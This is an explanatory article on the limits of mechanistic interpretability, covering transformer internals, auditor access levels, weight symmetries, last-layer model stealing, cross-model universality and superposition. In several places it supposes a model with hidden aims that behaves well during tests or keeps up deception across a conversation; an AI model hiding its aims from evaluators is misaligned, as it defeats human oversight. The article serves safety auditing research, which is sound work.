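# The limits of mechanistic interpretability: when a transformer's internal features cannot be reconstructed or audited from outside

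## The parts of a transformer and the access an outsider has

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. For each input, a network uses its weights, which are numbers set during training and then fixed, to compute other numbers called activations. Researchers study both to find which properties of the input the network represents and how it uses them to produce an answer.

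The field exists because engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but not the program that the trained network ends up running. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces attempts to look inside networks back to the 1980s. In 2015 and 2016, researchers who inspected neurons by hand in an older kind of network found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In 2020, researchers in a programme called Circuits proposed that whole networks consist of such interpretable pieces, joined by algorithms a person could follow. Much of the current interest comes from AI safety. Testing a model's outputs can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out, and a model with hidden aims might behave well during tests. An auditor who could read the computation itself would be in a stronger position.

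### One token's path through a transformer

The transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, underlies ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. This section uses the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" as an example and follows its last token, "of".

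The model first looks up "of" in a table and retrieves a list of $d$ numbers, the token's embedding. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that each token carries through the network. The network itself is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Both parts compute something from the residual stream and add the result back to it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens as they enter block $\ell$, the block makes two updates:

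$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

(These equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a workable range.)

Attention is the only part that moves information from one token to another. An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, all of length $d_{\text{head}}$. For the token at position $t$, the head scores each position $t'$ up to and including $t$ by how well the key there matches the query, and then adds up the values in proportion:

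$$a_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{t'} a_{t,t'}\, v_{t'}$$

The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so the weights $a_{t,t'}$ are positive and sum to one. The matrix $W_O$ converts the weighted sum of value vectors back to length $d$. In the example, a head that gives "Tower" a large weight would copy information about the landmark into the vector for "of".

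The MLP then works on each token separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately. In the original transformer, $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each resulting number is the output of one neuron. $W_2$ holds a fixed vector for every neuron, and the MLP adds these vectors to the residual stream in proportion to the neurons' outputs. Barez and colleagues say that MLPs often retrieve facts, so an MLP is a likely place for information about Paris to enter the vector for "of". Some recent models use mixture-of-experts layers, which hold many MLPs and send each token through only a few of them.

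After the last block, one more matrix turns the final vector for "of" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and "Paris" should have one of the highest. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

Since every layer only adds to the residual stream, the final vector is a sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\right)$$

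This is much of why researchers find transformers comparatively easy to take apart. They can ask how much each term raised the logit for "Paris", but the terms are not independent causes, because each layer's output depends on what earlier layers wrote. The record is also long. In a model with 32 blocks and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, which is small by current standards, one token produces 131,072 residual-stream values, and about half a million neuron outputs if the MLPs are four times as wide as the stream.

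### What researchers look for in the activations

A feature is a property of the input or the computation that the network represents internally, such as the text being about Paris or a quotation still being open. Researchers disagree about what form features take. Barez and colleagues ask that a feature pass a causal test as well as a correlational one, meaning that strengthening or suppressing it should change the associated behaviour.

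Looking for features in single neurons often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher thinks carries out a particular behaviour. One candidate would be the heads that bring information about the Eiffel Tower to the last token, together with the MLPs that then raise the logit for "Paris".

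One common method is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher might record activations on thousands of sentences, label each sentence as being about France or not, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, although the model may not use it.

Activation patching replaces part of one run's activations with those of another run and measures how the output changes. A researcher could run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", replace the last token's activation at some block with the one from the same prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and see whether the top answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". If it does, the activation at that point carries information that affects the answer.

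Probing requires only reading activations, while patching also requires overwriting them. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, lists inspecting and modifying a model's internals as separate kinds of access.

### Who can see and change what

The usual names for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines them in the way that much of the later work on AI audits follows, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) details what each level can include. The table refers to gradients, which measure how much a chosen quantity, such as the logit for "Paris", would shift if one of the network's internal numbers changed slightly, and to fine-tuning, which is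 further training of a finished model.

| Access | What a person can record | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs, and sometimes the model's written reasoning | The prompt; by arrangement, the safety filters or the version of the model |
| Grey-box | Also logits or probabilities, and sometimes selected activations | Also the way the system picks tokens; sometimes the weights, indirectly, through fine-tuning on chosen data |
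| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients | Any weight or activation, and the objective used in fine-tuning |

Researchers don't fully agree on the borders between these types of access. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning among the techniques that need something close to white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes training data in white-box access, but Casper and colleagues put it under "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. The narrower definition of white-box access is more helpful here, because someone can have all of a model's weights without knowing what text it was trained on.

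Casper and colleagues also describe de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Auditors can do mechanistic interpretability with this access. Instead of refusing access, a company that fears theft of its weights can keep the model on its own servers and let the auditor work through an interface or on site.

The developer has all of this, plus the training data and the saved versions of the model from earlier in training. Outside evaluators of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, usually have far less. Brundage and colleagues call black-box access typical of most current third-party evaluations. Evaluators also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice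 for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days in most cases. An ordinary subscriber has black-box access with the safety filters on.

Embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company, are a recent addition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from the nonprofit METR now has "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four such groups. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months under "scoped rules of access", as described in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). How much of the model's internals such a team can examine depends on the scope it has agreed.

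Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are published, has full white-box access and can copy the model freely. The developer usually doesn't release the training data, however. The access can also be hard to use if the model is very large. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* treats just recording the activations of a trillion-parameter model as an engineering problem in its own right. The complications it mentions include mixture-of-experts layers and long chains of reasoning.

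### Four meanings of "cannot be reconstructed"

Someone who claims that a model's internal features cannot be reconstructed could mean four rather different things.

The claim that a transformer's internal features cannot be audited from outside may mean that the developer withholds the data. A person who has only the model's answers about the Eiffel Tower does not have the activations that produced them. The obstacle is a decision the company could reverse. Anthropic gives the usual reasons for not publishing everything: some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive.

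Even complete data may fit several explanations. If two neurons always have the same output, a researcher will record (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on. The neurons might represent two features, one each, that always occur together, or a single feature spread across both. A perfect recording fits both explanations. Researchers call an explanation identifiable when it is the only one that fits the available evidence and criteria. The problem also arises in real models. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that it may not be the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one.

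The computation required is another obstacle. A model with 32 blocks and 32 attention heads in each has 1,024 heads. These form $2^{1024}$ subsets, a number with 309 digits, and any subset could in principle be the circuit for some behaviour. Researchers use shortcuts instead of testing them all, and a shortcut can miss the right subset. Barez and colleagues also point out that most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one particular token. The behaviour an auditor cares about, such as a deception that a model keeps up through a long conversation, may extend over thousands of tokens.

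Finally, there may be no way to check an explanation of a network's internals. An engineer who reverse-engineers a commercial program can at least hope that its source code exists somewhere, but a trained network has no such document. If a researcher's explanation of an activation is "the text is about a French landmark", there is no known correct answer to compare it with. Patching is a partial substitute, since a wrong explanation will tend to predict the wrong effects. But a successful patch may have caught only one of several mechanisms that produce the behaviour together, and Barez and colleagues stress how hard it is to tell whether the mechanism found is sufficient.

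Full white-box access removes only the first of these obstacles, the withholding of data. Under the narrower definition, it provides the weights and activations but not the training set. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch. But reproducing a system is different from explaining it, since someone can download an exact copy of an open-weight model within hours without understanding it any better.

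White-box access eases the other difficulties. Activations rule out some explanations that the outputs alone would allow, gradients make searches faster, and patching provides a way to test explanations. But the difficulties remain, even for the developer, who has had every number from the start. Barez and colleagues regard the present limits of mechanistic analysis as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. That seems right about the computational difficulties, which better algorithms and more computing power should ease. It is less clearly right about explanations that fit the data equally well, because choosing between them requires a further criterion or a new experiment, however much computing power is available.

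## What a model's outputs reveal about its internals

Two networks can give the same answer to every possible input and still compute it differently. The absolute value of a number is enough to show this. The example uses ReLU, the name of the function $\sigma$ in the original transformer, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two engineers build these networks:

$$A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad B(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$$

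Network A has two neurons, one that responds to positive inputs and one to negative inputs. Network B has a single neuron and a skip connection, which carries $x$ directly to the output, where the network subtracts it.

| Input | Neurons in A | Output of A | Neuron in B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| −3 | 0 and 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

Networks A and B give the same output for every number, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart. But only A has a neuron for negative numbers. If a researcher forces every neuron to zero, the outputs also differ. A outputs 0 whatever the input, while B outputs $-x$, which is still correct for negative numbers.

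Nobody can test a language model on every input, so an outsider knows even less about its internals. Barez and colleagues point out that when two models behave the same way, one may rely on features that generalise well and the other on brittle shortcuts. A better test could expose the shortcut if the models would disagree on some untried prompt, but no better test exists for networks A and B.

### Changing the weights without changing the outputs

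Every transformer has a vast number of alternative weight settings that produce identical outputs. The 2024 paper *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* defines a symmetry as any map $\phi$ on a network's parameters $\theta$ that leaves the function unchanged, so that $f_{\phi(\theta)}(x) = f_\theta(x)$ for every input $x$.

Reordering the neurons of an MLP is the simplest case. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, which shuffles the entries of a vector, then

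$$W_2 P^\top \sigma(P W_1 h + P b_1) + b_2 = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The equation holds because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately and $P^\top$ undoes the reordering. An MLP with 16,384 neurons has 16,384! orderings, a number with almost 62,000 digits. Reordering doesn't hinder interpretation, because it changes only how the neurons are numbered.

Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can change its activation without changing the MLP's output. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so an engineer can multiply the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The activation becomes ten times larger and the MLP's output stays the same, so the size of an activation means little by itself. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists this symmetry for functions that scale the way ReLU does. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, does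 not scale this way, and according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), an MLP that uses it has only the symmetry of reordering its neurons.

Attention heads can be reordered too without changing the model's output, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes. The weights within each head can also change without affecting its output, which depends on the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ only through their product. For any invertible matrix $R$, replacing $W_V$ with $R W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^{-1}$ transforms the value vectors by $R$ but leaves what the head writes to the residual stream unchanged. This is one reason why, as *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes, value directions are not uniquely identifiable.

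A rotation of the residual stream involves every layer at once. Let $U$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that $U^\top U = I$. The engineer multiplies the embeddings by $U$, along with every matrix and bias that writes to the stream. Each matrix $M$ that reads from the stream becomes $M U^\top$. The stream now carries $Uh$ instead of $h$, but every layer receives what it received before:

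$$(M U^\top)(U h) = M h$$

The matrix that produces the logits also reads from the stream, so the logits don't change either.

Layer normalisation restricts which matrices $U$ will work. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, worked out the conditions:

- Without normalisation, any invertible matrix works, with its inverse on the reading side.
- RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation leaves that size alone, so any orthogonal $U$ works, provided the engineer also adjusts the next matrix for the learned scale factors that RMSNorm applies to each coordinate.
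- LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries. Here $U$ must also map the vector of all ones to itself or to its negative.

*ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, derives the same exact invariance for modern transformers with RMSNorm.

Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream tracked whether a text was about France. After a 45-degree rotation that mixes it with another coordinate, both would carry part of that information. Someone who reads the stream one coordinate at a time would then describe the original and rotated models differently, even though they behave identically. Barez and colleagues say that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that no operation in the network singles out its individual coordinates.

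A rotation preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, so a probe rotated along with the stream works exactly as well as before. In this sense the rotated model performs the same computation in different coordinates, whereas networks A and B perform different computations. A researcher could still calculate $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ from the internals of B by subtracting $x$ from the neuron's output, even though B has no neuron that computes it.

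### What outputs can pin down

A transformer's outputs rule out some explanations of how it works internally. If replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes its answer from "Paris" to "Rome", attention must have carried information about the landmark to the last token. An outsider can conclude this without seeing any activations, but cannot tell which heads were involved or what form the information took. Outputs also rule out any proposed mechanism that predicts "Rome" where the model answers "Paris".

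A complete list of output scores reveals something more exact. Let $g$ be the final vector for a token after the last normalisation, with $d$ entries, and let $W$ be the matrix that converts it into logits, so that

$$z = W g$$

A vocabulary might hold 100,000 tokens while the final vector has $d = 4{,}096$ entries, so the model expands a short list of numbers into a much longer one. In a toy model with $d = 2$ and a three-token vocabulary, each score vector has three entries but is always a combination of the two columns of $W$, so all the score vectors lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. Someone who saw enough of them would notice the plane and infer that the final vector had two entries.

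The same reasoning applies to a full-size model. If the columns of $G$ are the final vectors for many prompts, the score vectors form the matrix $Z = WG$. Its rank, the number of independent directions among its columns, cannot exceed $d$, and it equals $d$ if $W$ and $G$ both have rank $d$. The rank counts the dimensions the model uses, which may be fewer than $d$. For the small version of GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues found 757 instead of the official 768, and traced the gap to the model itself.

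The scores determine $W$ only up to an invertible linear map, because for any invertible $S$

$$W g = (W S^{-1})(S g)$$

An outsider cannot tell whether the model contains $W$ and $g$ or $WS^{-1}$ and $Sg$. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that knowing how the last normalisation works narrows this ambiguity to an orthogonal map, because normalisation places the final vectors on a sphere. For $d = 4{,}096$, this cuts the undetermined numbers from about 16.8 million to about 8.4 million. The rest cannot be recovered, because rotated models give identical outputs.

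A model's full set of output scores, $z = Wg$, is almost as informative as its final activation, $g$. If $W$ has rank $d$, the dimension of $g$, any linear probe that works on $g$ has an equivalent that works on $z$. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used this relationship to recover the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to an invertible linear transformation. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder.

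None of this gives access to the earlier layers, because the argument relies only on the last step being a matrix that turns a few numbers into many. The earlier layers are all inside $g$, and any stack of blocks that produced the same $g$ would produce the same scores. An outsider learns the width of the earlier blocks, since the residual stream has the same width throughout, but not how many blocks there are, what their heads attend to or which features they represent. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* extends the analysis one layer further down, where the shape of the set of final vectors can sometimes reveal a bottleneck, but this only gives information about size and leaves the features unknown.

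### What an API exposes now

Most outsiders don't get a model's scores for every possible next token. An API is the interface through which customers' programs send prompts to a model. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option that returns at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, with their log probabilities, on models that support it. None of the documented request settings returns activations or the full set of scores.

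Some of OpenAI's strongest models return text without any log probabilities. The company's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do.

### Open models as stand-ins

Someone without access to a closed model's internals can study an open-weight model instead. Whether the findings carry over depends on universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks develop similar internals. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which models share algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong version, in which the representations themselves converge. They see support for the weak version in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models, but there is less evidence for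 the strong version.

Some of the best recent evidence for shared features comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary, and researchers treat the entries as candidate features. Each model usually gets its own dictionary, but in *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model kept its own encoder and decoder to translate between its activations and the shared entries.

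The shared dictionary retained 96.6% of the variance that separate SAEs explained. When each model selected entries independently, the typical entry's activity correlated at 0.785 across models, 1.8 times as high as when researchers matched separately trained SAEs. Descriptions of entries also carried over. Those that scored at least 0.9 for clarity in one model averaged 0.85 across all four, though only about 17% of descriptions scored that high. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for an SAE that activates 32 of its 32,768 entries at a time. On matched text, any two of its four models shared about 24 of the 32 active entries, as did pairs that included OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE.

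These results show that researchers can build a common dictionary for different models, but not necessarily that the models had the same features all along. The training in *SharedSAE* rewards agreement directly, because it uses one model's entries to reconstruct another's activations. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this and partly address it by freezing the dictionary and attaching new models, which fitted nearly as well as they did with their own SAEs. They also found that the entries' roles were less consistent across models. Scores for how an entry relates to the input and to the output correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48 between models, so two models may both have an entry for French landmarks but use it differently.

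Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, give a reason to expect such differences. They compared 16 open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment, ignores rotations and scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two models arrange their representations of the same inputs. They split each model's layers at the first one where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. Similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They therefore expect findings about how models process input to transfer between models, but expect most findings about reasoning in late layers not to. Mathematics may be a partial exception. The models were more alike on maths problems that most of them solved, perhaps because arithmetic has few correct methods.

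The size of that drop depends heavily on how layers are grouped. The same paper reports a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers when it groups layers by depth alone. High scores are also hard to interpret. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 against one another, while trained models scored 0.612, so much of the similarity seems to come from the transformer design, and training seems to push the models apart.

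Measures of this kind have also misled researchers about convergence. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that greater width or depth can inflate similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores obtained after randomly shuffling which inputs correspond. Most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which inputs are close neighbours, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, but not in how far apart those inputs are.

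*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that the comparison had mixed up whether models agree on which items are connected with whether they agree on exact distances. When the two were tested separately, agreement about connections held up both at the large scale and among neighbours, while agreement about distances was much weaker at both. The tests compared vision models with language models, and video with text, so they are only indirect evidence about two chatbots. Still, models could agree on all these connections and have quite different feature directions.

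The best stand-in for a target model is one with the same architecture. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that such models, trained from different random starting points, compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. In its experiments on models of up to 70 million parameters, a single batch of activations was enough to learn the rotation. The weights still differed after the rotation, because an MLP or attention layer can produce the same results with different parameters.

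All of these translations, whether by rotation, adapter or shared dictionary, require activations from both models. An outsider has none from the closed model, and so can't fit a translation or check whether one exists. The outsider can still take a hypothesis from the open model and test it on the closed model's outputs. Suppose a researcher finds that an open model places any tower with a French name in Paris, and traces the error to a feature. If the closed model makes the same error, the researcher has learned something useful about its behaviour, but the cause could still be different, as it could be for networks A and B.

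The evidence for shared dictionaries also comes from models of one or two billion parameters, and may not extend to larger ones. Even strong universality would not be enough for an audit. Universality concerns what models have in common, but an auditor often wants to know what is unusual about one model, such as a hidden aim it acquired in training. A stand-in without that training would not reveal that aim.

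## Superposition: storing more features than there are dimensions

An auditor with white-box access can record every number in the residual stream and still not be able to list the features it represents. If each feature had its own dimension, a stream with 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 4,096 features. Under superposition, the same stream might hold a million features as overlapping directions.

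*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) connects superposition to safety. A complete list of a model's features would let researchers check, for example, that no feature related to deception takes part in a particular circuit. Without superposition, they could build the list by finding one feature's direction, removing it from the activations and searching what remains. With superposition, the directions overlap, so removing one feature also removes part of others.

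### A small network that learns to share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on artificial data, so they knew exactly what the features were. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature's number is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $d$ numbers, with $d$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

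$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$. The entry of $W^\top W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product $w_i \cdot w_j$, which is how strongly feature $j$ shows up when the network reads feature $i$. This leakage is called interference. A negative bias $b$ lets the network cut off small amounts of it. Training minimises the average of

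$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance that the researchers assigned to feature $i$.

Without the ReLU, the network stored only the $d$ most important features. With the ReLU, the outcome depended on sparsity. One experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. When all the features were active all the time, the network again stored only the top five. As the features became sparser, it stored extra ones, at first by giving pairs of less important features exactly opposite directions. At higher sparsity, it packed more features into the same dimensions, and the most important features began to share dimensions too.

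Sparse features can share a dimension because they are rarely active at the same time. Suppose two equally important features share one dimension, with directions $+1$ and $-1$, and each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other. If only the first is active, with value 0.8, the readouts are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU changes the second to zero, which is correct. The readout fails only when both are active, on one input in 10,000. If the dimension stored only the first feature, the network would miss the second on one input in 100.

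When Elhage and colleagues varied how sparse both features were and how important the second was, the model switched abruptly between ignoring the second feature, letting it share the dimension and giving it the whole dimension. Features that were often active at the same time tended to get perpendicular directions, which don't interfere, while features that never occurred together tended to share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

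In a larger network, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this regularity is partly specific to the toy model. The triangle, in which three features share two dimensions, is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Three features in a plane

Place three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

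$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two is $-\tfrac12$, so each active feature lowers the readouts of the other two by half its own value. With the bias at zero and every active feature equal to 1, the network behaves as follows:

| Active features | Stored vector $h$ | Readouts before ReLU | Readouts after ReLU |
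|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. When two are active, it recovers the right features but at half their true size. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the stored vector is the same as if none were active.

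The readout causes the error when two features are active, since the stored vector still contains the answer. A better decoder would subtract the smallest readout from all three and divide by 1.5. This turns 0.5, 0.5, −1 into 1.5, 1.5, 0 and then into the correct values, 1, 1, 0. The method works whenever at least one of the three features is absent. When all three are active, no decoder can recover their values because the stored vector no longer contains enough information.

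*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to store colours, with one direction each for red, green and blue. A dark red (red at one third, no green or blue) lands on the same point as a salmon (red at 1, green and blue at two thirds), because the two colours differ by equal amounts of all three primaries, which cancel. If no colour may contain more than two primaries, each point represents only one colour, but the scheme cannot represent salmon or white.

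### How many features can be active at once

For a larger set of directions, all of length 1, the usual measure of crowding is the coherence $\mu$, the largest overlap between any two:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j|$$

However carefully someone arranges $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, the coherence cannot fall below the Welch bound:

$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, so no arrangement overlaps less than the triangle. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.0156.

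Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements, has a standard guarantee based on coherence. If at most $k$ features are active, a decoder can recover every possible combination exactly provided that

$$k < \frac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right)$$

At a coherence of 0.0156, the right-hand side is about 32.6, so the guarantee covers at most 32 active features. For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the coherence would be higher, around 0.11, and the guarantee would cover only about five active features.

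The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the triangle, it guarantees recovery of only one active feature. The subtraction method recovers any two, but it relies on features never being negative, which the guarantee does not assume.

The guarantee is also strict because it has to hold for the worst combination of features. If $k$ features are active, interference can shift a readout by up to about $k\mu$, but only if every feature shifts it in the same direction, and usually their effects partly cancel. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) puts the typical interference for random directions at around $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 100 active features and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.16, which is small compared with a feature of size 1. The worst-case limit is about 1.5, even with the best possible directions.

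More powerful decoders do much better than the coherence guarantee suggests. Out of all the combinations of features that could have produced an activation, they search for the one with the least total activity. For suitable directions this search succeeds when $d$ is some constant times

$$k \log(n/k)$$

so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if $k$ stays fixed. It may not stay fixed. As Elhage and colleagues point out, if each feature is active on a set fraction of inputs, adding features also raises the number active at once. The number of features that fit then grows only in proportion to $d$.

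The next layer of a network can't run such a search in a single step, because it can only take weighted sums of the activations and pass them through a simple function. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of dimensions a layer needs grows roughly as $k^2$ if each of $n$ features must be readable with its own linear probe, for any combination of $k$ active features. Up to constants, $k^2 \log n$ dimensions are enough and $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ are necessary. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe makes little difference.

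Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same split for the toy model's own readout when features are either on or off. The readout can handle on the order of $\sqrt d$ active features if it must identify them in every combination, and on the order of $d/\log n$ if the active features are random and a small chance of failure is acceptable.

The table applies these results to a million features in 4,096 dimensions. The last two figures come from formulas that Li and colleagues derive or cite. Those formulas are exact only in the limit of very large sizes, so the figures are rough.

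| Method of recovery | Directions | Combinations covered | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence guarantee | Best possible | All | 32 |
| Coherence guarantee | Random | All | About 5 |
| One threshold per feature | Random | Nearly all | About 60 |
| Search for the least total activity | Random | Nearly all | About 250 |

The difference between "all" and "nearly all" matters when someone is trying to make the model fail, because they can look for inputs whose interference adds up. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input as superposition formed. They hesitate to say how much of real models' vulnerability comes from superposition.

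### Recovery without the dictionary

All these recovery results assume that the dictionary, the set of directions in $W$, is known. An auditor does not have it and must work out from a large collection of activations both what the directions are and which are active on each input. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to do this, but the guarantee of 32 active features does not apply when the dictionary is estimated.

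*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which the true dictionary can be distinguished from its rivals. Suppose the inputs include every combination of features, and no other dictionary is both smaller than a given rival and able to describe the inputs with fewer active features. If that rival differs from the true dictionary, it must use at least twice as many active features on some input. The paper compares this to removing a word from a language, after which speakers could still describe every situation but would need twice as many words for at least one. This result supports preferring the sparsest explanation, but real text is unlikely to contain every combination of a million features, and an auditor cannot separate features that always occur together.

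"The direction of a feature" can be ambiguous. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction that a network adds to its activations when a feature is present from the direction that a probe uses to read the feature. They constructed an example in which these two directions are almost perpendicular for every feature and the directions the network adds are all nearly parallel to one another, yet the probes still work. A probe's direction needs to be nearly perpendicular to the directions the network adds for the other features. Such arrangements require long vectors. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1, each feature's two directions must nearly coincide.

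### Computing in superposition

Besides storing features and reading them back, a layer has to compute new features from old ones. It can also do this with fewer neurons than features.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of every input feature. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, like network A above, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features. But when the researchers gave a 40-neuron network 100 features that were sparse enough, it computed approximate absolute values for more than 40 of them.

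A smaller example shows part of the method. One neuron reads two features with weights 2 and −½, and writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. If the second feature is −1, the neuron's value is ½, so it adds the correct 1 to the second output and only 0.25 to the first. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's value is 2, so it adds the correct 1 to the first output but also adds 4 to the second, which should be zero. Another neuron is also activated by the first feature and pushes the second output well below zero, where the final ReLU removes the error. Someone who studied either neuron alone would have trouble seeing what it was for.

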